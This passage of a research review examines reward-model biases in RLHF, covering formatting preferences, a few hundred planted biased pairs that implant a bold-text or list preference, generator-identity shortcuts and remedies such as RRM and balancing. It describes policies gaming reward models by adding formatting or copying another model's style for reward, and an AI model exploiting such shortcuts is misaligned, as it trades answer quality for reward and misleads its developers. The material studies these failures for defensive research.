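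*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted uses of formatting in the chosen and rejected responses of several preference datasets. These included about 50,000 comparisons between models' answers by users of the website Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 by GPT-4 for AlpacaEval.

| Share of responses with | People: chosen, rejected | GPT-4: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6%, 4.5% | 42.8%, 16.8% |
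| A list | 38.8%, 31.7% | 61.7%, 50.0% |
| An exclamation mark | 18.5%, 15.8% | 23.3%, 21.8% |
| An emoji | 0.7%, 0.6% | 2.0%, 1.4% |

These shares don't show that the formatting influenced anyone's choice. The chosen responses were also longer in both datasets, and a long answer has more room for a list. Better models may simply use more bold text.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of each feature by removing only that feature from 200 responses that had it. The next table shows how often five judges preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The first two judges are language models that compare answers, and the other three are reward models.

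| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

All five favoured bold text, but they differed on emojis. FsfairX's bias against emojis matches a tiny imbalance in its training data, where 0.49% of chosen responses and 0.61% of rejected ones contain an emoji. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

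A high win rate shows that a preference is consistent, not that it is large. A reward model that added 0.01 points to any answer with bold text would score 100% on this test. Zhang and colleagues do give two examples in which formatting outweighed content for GPT-4. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two correct solutions until bold text was added to the other. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

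### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues next measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They built about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from various models. They removed every pair that contained the format under study, then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. They then trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

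| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.70% is about 500 pairs. So few are enough because the other 99% of pairs lack the feature and therefore don't affect its reward, as in the stock-phrase example. In the added pairs, the formatted response always wins and differs from the other response only in format. Ordinary data would also contain formatted answers that lost, so the same effect would probably require more biased pairs.

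The 57.5% in the first row is about two standard errors above 50%, so it could be chance. If it is real, the reward model favoured bold text even though its preference pairs contained none. The bias may have come from the Llama model, whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions. In that case, filtering the preference data could not remove it.

### From the reward model to the policy

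Best-of-N sampling increased the formatting only moderately. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 256 answers raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. This reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of the matched pairs, but the reward for bold text was evidently small compared with the effect of other differences between answers. If it had outweighed them, nearly every prompt that sometimes produced a bold answer would have ended up with one.

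Training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues used the same reward model to train a policy that rarely wrote bold text. They compared one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with fresh answers each time, and PPO, scoring the same number of answers for each method.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Accuracy on GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
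| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

In the three-round version, each round's policy became the reference policy for the next. This weakens the KL penalty's protection, as with the creature words. The maths scores show that heavier formatting can accompany either better or worse answers, so we can't tell from the amount of formatting whether a policy has improved.

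The planted bias may not have been necessary. Other researchers had trained a policy from the same starting point, also with repeated rounds of DPO, but using a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

### Deleting pairs or adding a second output

A reward model trained on the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. The first of two remedies Zhang and colleagues tried was to delete every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data.

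The second adapts the two-output design that Chen and colleagues used for length, so that the discarded output tracks formatting instead. This requires counting how often each format appears. Zhang and colleagues counted bold words and list items. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects scores after training, counts double asterisks.

Bold text is much rarer than length differences. Many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation the method relies on unstable. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that contain the format and skipping the correction in batches without it. They measured accuracy on RewardBench after removing test pairs where only one response had the format.

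| Remedy | Bold, list preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0%, 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs | 49.0%, 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Second output, with grouping | 50.5%, 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias but made the reward model worse in every category. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset. That is likely, but a reward model may also learn something from answers with lists that it doesn't learn from other answers. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs would have tested their explanation. The second output removed the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected model, so the effect on a policy's formatting is unknown.

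### Why averaging reward models keeps a shared bias

Another possible remedy is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version on the same preference data. They combined the scores of five reward models at a time, using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

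Suppose two answers are equally good, but one contains a feature that some reward models overvalue. The table shows how much that feature raises the answer's combined score under each way of combining the scores, both when one model overvalues it and when all five do.

| Extra reward from the five models | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
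| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The median and the mean minus the standard deviation eliminate the first error, and even the mean reduces it to a fifth. None of the three reduces the second error much, because the models agree, which looks like confidence.

Ensembles did improve the answers overall. In best-of-N selection of summaries, the average single reward model of the largest size had a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model reached 87.3%, and one with five different pretrained models reached 90%. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant against an ensemble with different pretrained models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. It rose to a similar level when they trained against any one of three of the five members alone.

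This was hard to predict from the preference data, because lists appeared in about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses. In the stock-phrase example, a feature equally common in both would earn no reward. The reward models may have rewarded something that tends to accompany lists, or extended a pattern from their training data to answers unlike those they were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues favour the second explanation. The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, but they can all make the same mistake on answers far from the training data. Comparing how often a format appears in chosen and rejected responses can therefore miss a shortcut that a trained policy will find.

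Later methods reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) reduce the compute that ensembles need, for example by averaging the reward models' parameters. If every model has learned the same bias, averaging is unlikely to remove it either.

### Formats that go with particular prompts

A reward model that never saw a format used in the wrong place can also reward that format when the user didn't ask for it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this prompt-template bias. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for giving every answer to one prompt a higher score than every answer to another. Because the model reads the prompt and the response together, it may attach this bonus to the usual format of the response instead of to the prompt alone, where it would be harmless.

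If requests for technology articles are answered only with technology articles, and requests for advertisements only with advertisements, no pair in the training data compares an article with an advertisement. If the reward model gives articles a high score, the data can't correct it, and the policy may start writing articles for users who want advertisements. In one example, a user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article higher than an advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15).

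The proposed correction adds an output C that reads only the prompt and learns to predict the average reward for answers to it. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss, with a small weight:

(r(x, chosen) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))²

During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts C(x) from the reward. In the example, the corrected model ranked the advertisement first, at −4.19, compared with −5.76 for the article.

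The subtraction can't explain this change, since it takes the same amount from the score of every answer to a prompt. It may make training more stable, but any change in the ranking must come from the penalty. For a given pair, the penalty is smallest when C is the average of the two scores, where it equals half the square of their difference. It therefore discourages large differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, but it has no term for format.

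The correction had mixed results. Used alone, it lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench's chat prompts from 89.7 to 74.0 and the trained policy's average on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 3.09 to 2.98. Combining it with a length correction raised the MT-Bench average to 3.67. Wang, Shi and colleagues also report gains on some tests of knowledge and reading, but they don't measure how often the trained policies used the format the user requested. Narrow training data plausibly causes the bias, but the evidence that this method removes it is weak.

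### Comparing reward models with people

Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as unbiased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues instead judge a reward model by whether it favours a feature about as often as people do. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any accidental effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models tested were all trained on the same preference dataset, assembled by Skywork.

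On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models were close to neutral about jargon because they had failed to learn that people dislike it.

Structure was the exception. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. The two disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs, but two judges who each chose the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree in only about 19%. Much of the agreement therefore reflects a shared general preference for structure, so it is weaker evidence that reward models can distinguish helpful lists from unhelpful ones.

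To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the label the same. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with other examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) finds the biases automatically, then builds the same kind of pair. The table shows how the disagreement with people changed, in percentage points.

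| Feature | Change in disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The other three results could be due to chance, but an increase in disagreement about structure is to be expected, because the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected response. This teaches the reward model to penalise the feature even where people like it. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the result as overcorrection. They did not train a policy.

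### When formatting helps the reader

These results support the objection that a filter on formatting can remove quality. People preferred the structured version of most answers, so a reward model that gave no weight to structure would often rank answers differently than they did. The evidence is limited to 100 short questions, and people may like the look of a list without understanding the answer any better. But a developer would need a reason to overrule such a consistent preference.

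Balancing the data can also do harm when formatting suits some prompts better than others. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a list and one without. Half are answers to how-to questions, where the list wins 80% of the time, and half are answers to personal questions, where it wins 50%. Overall, the list wins 65%. A filter that randomly drops 300 of the list's 650 wins brings this to 50%, with the following effect on each group:

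| Prompts | List wins before | List wins after | Reward for a list before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to questions | 80% | 68% | 1.39, 0.77 |
| Personal questions | 50% | 35% | 0, −0.62 |

A reward model that could distinguish how-to questions from personal ones had no bias to correct, but the filter made it penalize lists in answers to personal questions. The pooled length correction failed for a similar reason. Balancing within each kind of prompt would avoid the new penalty on lists, but it would also remove the reward for lists in how-to answers, where readers want them.

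A more modest aim is to stop formatting from outweighing correctness. The benchmark RM-Bench tests this with a "hard" set of answer pairs in which the style favours the wrong answer. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each training pair according to its estimated effect on benchmark results. This raised a reward model's accuracy on the hard set by 14.2 percentage points and preserved its overall accuracy, though the model did worse on some safety prompts. *SteerRM* (2026) compares matched Markdown and plain-text answers to find format features inside the reward model, and gained up to 13.2 points.

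In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied policies whose answers averaged about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers, far more than most answers need. Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum of the two separate drops. Either kind of formatting alone therefore earns much of the reward for having both, so a rollout filter that penalised only bold text would leave the policy with most of its incentive to format.

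They then trained policies against eight edited reward models, each with a higher or lower reward for particular formats. Two of the edits lowered the reward for headers and bold text and raised the reward for a closing summary. Under these two, answers became so long that 48% and 30% of them reached the length limit. None of the other six edits caused this, including two that lowered the rewards for both headers and summaries. The extra length therefore seems to have come from lowering the reward for headers and bold text while raising it for summaries.

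## Reward for the model that wrote the response

A reward model can learn to recognise a language model's overall writing style, as well as single features such as length, stock phrases and lists. Preference pairs often contain responses from language models, and each model leaves source artefacts. These are traces of who or what produced a text, such as frequent openings, typical lengths and formatting patterns. If one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model can predict the labels by recognising which model wrote each response.

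### An example with two generators

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts and gets one response to each from generator A and one from generator B. Labellers prefer A's response in 800 of the pairs. A reward model that can identify which generator wrote a response, but can't judge content, can agree with the labellers 80% of the time by always preferring A's response. The formula from the stock-phrase example puts the reward for A's responses above the reward for B's by log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

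The training data don't include which model wrote each response, so the reward model has to infer it from the text. Suppose model A uses a certain phrase in 60% of its responses, model B uses it in 10%, and labellers don't care about the phrase. When only one response in a pair contains the phrase, that response wins 76% of the time, because A usually wrote it and A's responses usually win. A reward model that could detect only this phrase would give the phrase a reward of about 1.1. At β = 0.5, the best policy would then use the phrase in about 52% of responses, up from 10%.

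If generator A's responses really are better, recognising them is a sound way to guess the better response in a pair with one from each generator. This stops being useful during reinforcement learning, when a single policy writes every response. Rewarding A's style then trains the policy to copy A's phrases, without helping to identify which of the policy's answers are more accurate.

### When the same generator always wins

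In 2025 Geng and colleagues proposed a recipe that needs no labellers. A larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, so the writer's identity predicts every label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single feature then predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller model's, guessing from the feature alone has an accuracy of

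1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

With the phrase rates of 60% and 10% given above, the accuracy is 75%. As in the stock-phrase example, more data from the same source would not reduce the bias.

The overall rates can also hide a stronger bias. If the larger model uses headings more than the smaller one in maths answers but less in history answers, the two gaps may cancel across the dataset. A model that takes the prompt into account can still use headings to predict the label in each subject.

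Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, on an existing preference dataset whose responses came from many generators and were ranked by a language model. They then replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of generators and trained the model again, repeating this for several pairs. The table shows the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points.

| Preference data | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
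|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many generators, ranked by a judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| One pair of generators (average over pairs) | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

The models were trained with DPO, so there was no separate reward model. During training, they separated chosen from rejected responses more easily when the data came from one pair of generators, but they gained less from that data, as would be expected if they were learning to recognise which model wrote each response.

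The original dataset had both a wider variety of generators and a judge, so the comparison changes two things at once. Curci and colleagues therefore added generators without a judge, which recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. A lack of variety among generators probably explains only part of the gap. Geng and colleagues had also reported gains comparable to those from judged data, so the recipe doesn't always fail.

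### Predicting video preferences without watching the videos

The clearest measurement of how much generator identity can predict comes from video. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks that test video reward models against human preferences. They built a predictor whose only input was which two generators made the videos in each pair.

The predictor uses five-fold cross-validation. Li and colleagues divided a benchmark's pairs into five parts. To predict a pair in one part, they picked whichever of its two generators had beaten the other more often in the remaining four parts. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every pair without using that pair's own label.

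| Benchmark | Generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

A predictor given only the generators' identities matched between 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels, more than most of the reward models did. It had an advantage, since it learned from other labels in the same benchmark. The labels could still be correct, because the generators differ widely in quality, with win rates from 16.8% to 80.9% on VideoGen-RewardBench. But a score of 75% on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model can judge anything more specific than which generator is better.

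Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this weakness by building pairs of videos that differ in one known property. PickScore, a reward model that scores each frame separately, was the most accurate at preferring a stronger generator's video to a weaker one's, averaging 81.3%. When the two videos contained the same frames but one had its segments shuffled, PickScore's accuracy was 45.0%, while people chose the unshuffled video every time.

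It is harder to show that a reward model relies on the generator's identity. VideoReward's training data included videos from two of the four generators in VBench-2.0. The next table compares each generator's win rate according to people and according to VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Win rate, people | Win rate, VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes (other versions) | 64.6% | 70.9% |
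| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both familiar generators and underrated both unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as a ranking learned from the training data, but calculate that the pattern would occur by chance one time in eight. A gap between the two win rates also isn't always a sign of bias. If a reward model consistently scored the better generator's videos slightly higher, that generator would win nearly every comparison, even though people sometimes prefer the other one.

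These percentages may not apply to text, where generators may be closer in quality and harder to tell apart. The same predictor would work on any text dataset that records which model wrote each response.

### Generator identity in text

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from 21 language models. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different random subsets and compared its performance on each pair of responses with and without that pair in the training data. They estimated that which models wrote the responses explained more of its performance than any other feature they examined, including complexity, politeness and sycophancy.

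The reward models favoured some generators, mostly the ones that people also favoured. Performance on unseen pairs fell substantially when people had preferred the other response to one from a favoured generator. It also fell when the same generator had written both responses, even on pairs in the training data. The second result is harder to interpret, because PRISM's pairs from one generator come largely from later turns in a conversation, and two responses from one model may be unusually similar. But both results are consistent with a reward model that scores responses partly by which generator wrote them.

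### Preference for a reward model's own base model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested in *RewardBench 2* whether reward models favour text from their own base model, the language model each was built from. They collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and scored them with many reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen.

Malik and colleagues grouped reward models by base model and found that each group ranked its own base model's responses higher than the other groups did. The difference was slight but statistically significant. They compared ranks because different reward models have different scales. Suppose Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's responses second out of eight on average, while Llama-based reward models rank the same responses fourth. The high rank from the Qwen-based models could mean that Qwen writes well, but quality can't explain the difference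 between the groups, because both scored identical text.

The effect remained in comparisons of only reward models trained on the same preference data, so the base model seems to contribute. Training data also mattered. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference dataset favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on a Skywork dataset did. The Tulu dataset contains responses from a Tulu model, which makes a source artefact plausible, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and in how their developers selected the pairs.

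### Measuring similarity to a model's style

*One Bias After Another* approaches the question by measuring how typical a response is of a given language model, whoever wrote it. For a model m, a prompt x and a response y, Fein and colleagues first calculated

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

Here P_m(y | x) is the probability that m would write exactly this response. They divided by bytes because models split text into tokens differently. Plain, predictable text scores highly under every model, so they then subtracted the median score from a panel of other models:

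Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

For example, suppose a 400-byte response has a log probability of −200 under model m, or −0.50 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.56. Then Δs_m is +0.06, so the response is more typical of m than of the others.

Fein and colleagues used ten language models and 4,800 responses that 24 models had written to realistic user prompts. For each reward model, they calculated the rank correlation between its rewards and Δs_m. The table gives the average absolute value of the ten correlations and some of the individual results.

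| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama-3.1-8B style | Qwen3-8B style | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
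| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |

The average correlation was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Every reward model had at least one correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. The largest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour the styles of models that are common in preference data. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B. A shared source of training data could explain this, but so could quality, if text typical of Qwen2.5-7B tends to be better than text typical of the other nine models. Several of the most negative correlations are with old or very small models, whose typical text is probably worse.

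The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, which was misleading for length. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B may predict maths answers especially well, and a reward model may score maths answers highly whatever their style. The dataset has two responses to each prompt, so responses could be compared within each prompt.

These figures also don't show much preference for a reward model's own base model. Skywork's Qwen 8B model is built on Qwen3-8B, but its rewards correlated at only 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B's. This doesn't contradict Malik and colleagues, who found only a slight preference and measured it on text that the base models had written.

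A controlled experiment could test whether preference data causes a reward model to favor one generator's style. A developer would train two reward models from the same base model on the same prompts and responses, but with different labels. When two answers were equally good, the labels would usually favor generator A in one dataset and generator B in the other. Any difference in how the two reward models scored A's style would then come from the labels.

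### Balancing generators across chosen and rejected

A data filter can make each generator win as often as it loses. In the two-generator example, the developer would randomly drop 600 of A's 800 wins, leaving 200 wins for each generator. With more than two generators, the simplified model gives no reward for identity if each generator wins half of its comparisons.

This works as intended if the reward model can recognise only the writer. It can go wrong if the reward model also recognises quality. Suppose labellers care only about quality, and A wins 80% of the time because it writes better answers. An accurate reward model would give no reward for A's style. Dropping three-quarters of A's wins divides the odds of an A win by 4, whatever the difference in quality between the two responses, and the reward model can fit this only by subtracting log 4, or about 1.4, from the scores of A's responses.

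| What the reward model recognises | Reward for A's style before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the writer | 1.4 | 0 |
| The writer and the quality of the answer | 0 | −1.4 |

A real reward model would fall between these cases, so exact balancing could remove a bias or create the opposite one. The filter also discards 60% of the data. As with lists, the developer would have to balance within each kind of prompt.

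There seems to be no published test of exact balancing by generator. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which Curci and colleagues added generators without a judge. If model size still decides the label, the largest generator never loses, so the data isn't balanced, but some individual habits become less informative. Suppose three generators of different sizes are paired equally often. A phrase that only the middle one uses appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't help predict the label. If the largest uses a phrase in 60% of responses and the other two use it in 10%, the phrase predicts 67% of the labels, down from 75% with two generators. This may be why adding generators helped only partly.

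Other methods keep all the pairs. Random pairing, which Liu and colleagues use in a broad form, puts every generator's responses on the losing side of some comparisons. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts reward models using language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which measure how much people like each model's responses. It reports that the adjusted reward models overvalue particular language models less and that the policies trained afterwards improve. Using human ratings as the target avoids treating all generators as equally good, but the reward model also picks up whatever style Chatbot Arena users favour.

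### Comparing responses from one generator

If the same model writes both responses in every pair, its identity can't predict the label. This removes the need to drop pairs for balance, and the reward model learns to compare answers from the same model, as it must during reinforcement learning. But two responses from one model may differ little, which can make them harder for labellers to rank.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test, using video. They trained a reward model on 160,000 pairs whose labels were determined by how the pairs were made. One kind, for example, matched an original video with a copy made to stutter by holding frames. In five of the eight kinds of pair, both videos came from the same generator. Leaving out the other three kinds lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 69.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 67.9% to 66.3% on GenAI-Bench. A reward model trained only on same-generator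 pairs can therefore predict human preferences between generators almost as well as one trained on all eight kinds, at least in this setting.

They also trained a video generator against the reward model that used all eight kinds of pair. People preferred its videos to those from a generator trained against VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgements. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the judgements covered only 80 prompts and the judges often disagreed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using one generator, because the two reward models also learned from different kinds of label.

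For text, Verhoeven and colleagues studied a second dataset, Community, in which one model writes all four responses at each turn of a conversation. This prevents reward models from using generator identity as a shortcut within a pair, but it doesn't remove other dataset biases. The reward models performed much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised something specific to that group.

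Malik and colleagues used the same control in part of their benchmark. To test whether reward models detect when a response breaks a precise instruction, they took all four responses to each prompt from one model, so that differences in general quality wouldn't determine the result. For factual questions, they tried both one generator and several, and found no clear difference in difficulty. This suggests that mixing generators does little harm when each supplies both right and wrong answers.

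### Sampling from the policy being trained

A developer can have the policy write both responses in each pair. The pairs then contain the kinds of differences that the reward model will have to judge during reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, the developer needs to collect new pairs, which is expensive when people provide the labels.

Both responses in a preference pair have to come from the policy. If a stronger model writes the other response and wins 80% of the time, the policy's style becomes a predictor of rejection. A reward model that learns only to distinguish the two writers would then score the policy's style 1.4 lower than the stronger model's, and the policy would earn reward by imitating the stronger model's habits.

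Fresh responses also don't correct a biased judge. Zhang and colleagues showed this by running repeated rounds of DPO with a reward model biased towards bold text.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of this kind of sampling on source artefacts. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model, which started with an average benchmark score of 54.1, against each of 17 reward models. Nine reasonably accurate reward models, built on Tulu models and trained at least partly on Tulu preference data, raised the score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama's instruction-tuned model were more accurate on RewardBench 2 but raised the score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Two others, built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's data, raised it to 57.0 and 58.5.

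A reward model therefore seems to work better when it shares its origins with the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the differences to mismatched base models and training prompts. Source artefacts might also contribute, since the Tulu data include responses from the starting policy, though mixed with responses from many other models. Testing the filter would require two reward models with the same base model and prompts, one trained on response pairs from the policy alone and the other on pairs from several models.

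## Choosing and adding training pairs to weaken a shortcut

Developers can balance generators or formats only once they know which feature to balance. Reward models also learn shortcuts that nobody has identified, so researchers have looked for more general ways to add, reweight or select preference pairs. Only some of these methods need a list of suspect features, and a rough one may be enough. Most rely on a reward model to decide which pairs matter, and that model may have the same shortcuts.

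### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues based their 2024 method, RRM (robust reward model), on a causal diagram. In it, the preference label depends both on how well each response answers the prompt and on artefacts such as length or a stock phrase, which a reader could spot without seeing the prompt. A good reward model would use only how well the responses answer the prompt. But in ordinary preference data both responses address the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt.

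RRM adds pairs whose labels depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice to match each example with two others. The three examples have six responses, which form the original pair and 14 new pairs for the original prompt. Eight of the new pairs set one of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is labeled the winner. The other six contain two borrowed responses and are labeled ties.

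Suppose the prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and its two partner prompts ask why the sky is blue and request a birthday toast. In all three examples, the chosen response uses bold text and the rejected one doesn't. The table counts how often a response with bold text beats one without it when every pair is judged as answers to the kettle question.

| Pairs | Number | Result for bold text |
|---|---|---|
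| Chosen kettle answer, rejected kettle answer | 1 | Wins |
| Chosen kettle answer, borrowed rejected response | 2 | Wins |
| Rejected kettle answer, borrowed chosen response | 2 | Loses |
| Borrowed chosen response, borrowed rejected response | 4 | Ties |
| Both responses bold, or neither | 6 | No effect |

Counting ties as half, bold text now wins 5 of the 9 pairs in which only one response has it, or 56%. For a reward model that can detect only bold text, the reward for bold text drops from unlimited to log(5/4), or about 0.22. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes an artefact's influence altogether, but it covers only the added pairs, and the original pair still favours bold text.

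Many of the new pairs add little to training, because a real reward model soon learns that a birthday toast doesn't answer a question about kettles. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the original pairs, which numbered roughly 700,000, and used it to score a random half of the new ones. They kept the pairs where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value. A tie has a correct value of 0.5, so they kept it only if the model gave one response at least a 70% chance of winning. They kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million scored pairs, bringing the total to 2.4 million. In the kettle example, these would include any pair in which the first model preferred a bold answer about the sky to a plain answer about the kettle.

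### RRM's effect on reward models and policies

Liu and colleagues built both reward models on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9b-it. Each takes both responses as input together and predicts which is preferred. Adding the pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat prompts (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety prompts (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average rose by only 1.2 points, and accuracy on reasoning fell again.

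They then used the reward models for best-of-N selection and for training policies. To train a policy, they had Gemma write five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Method and reward model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
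|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO, ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO, ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
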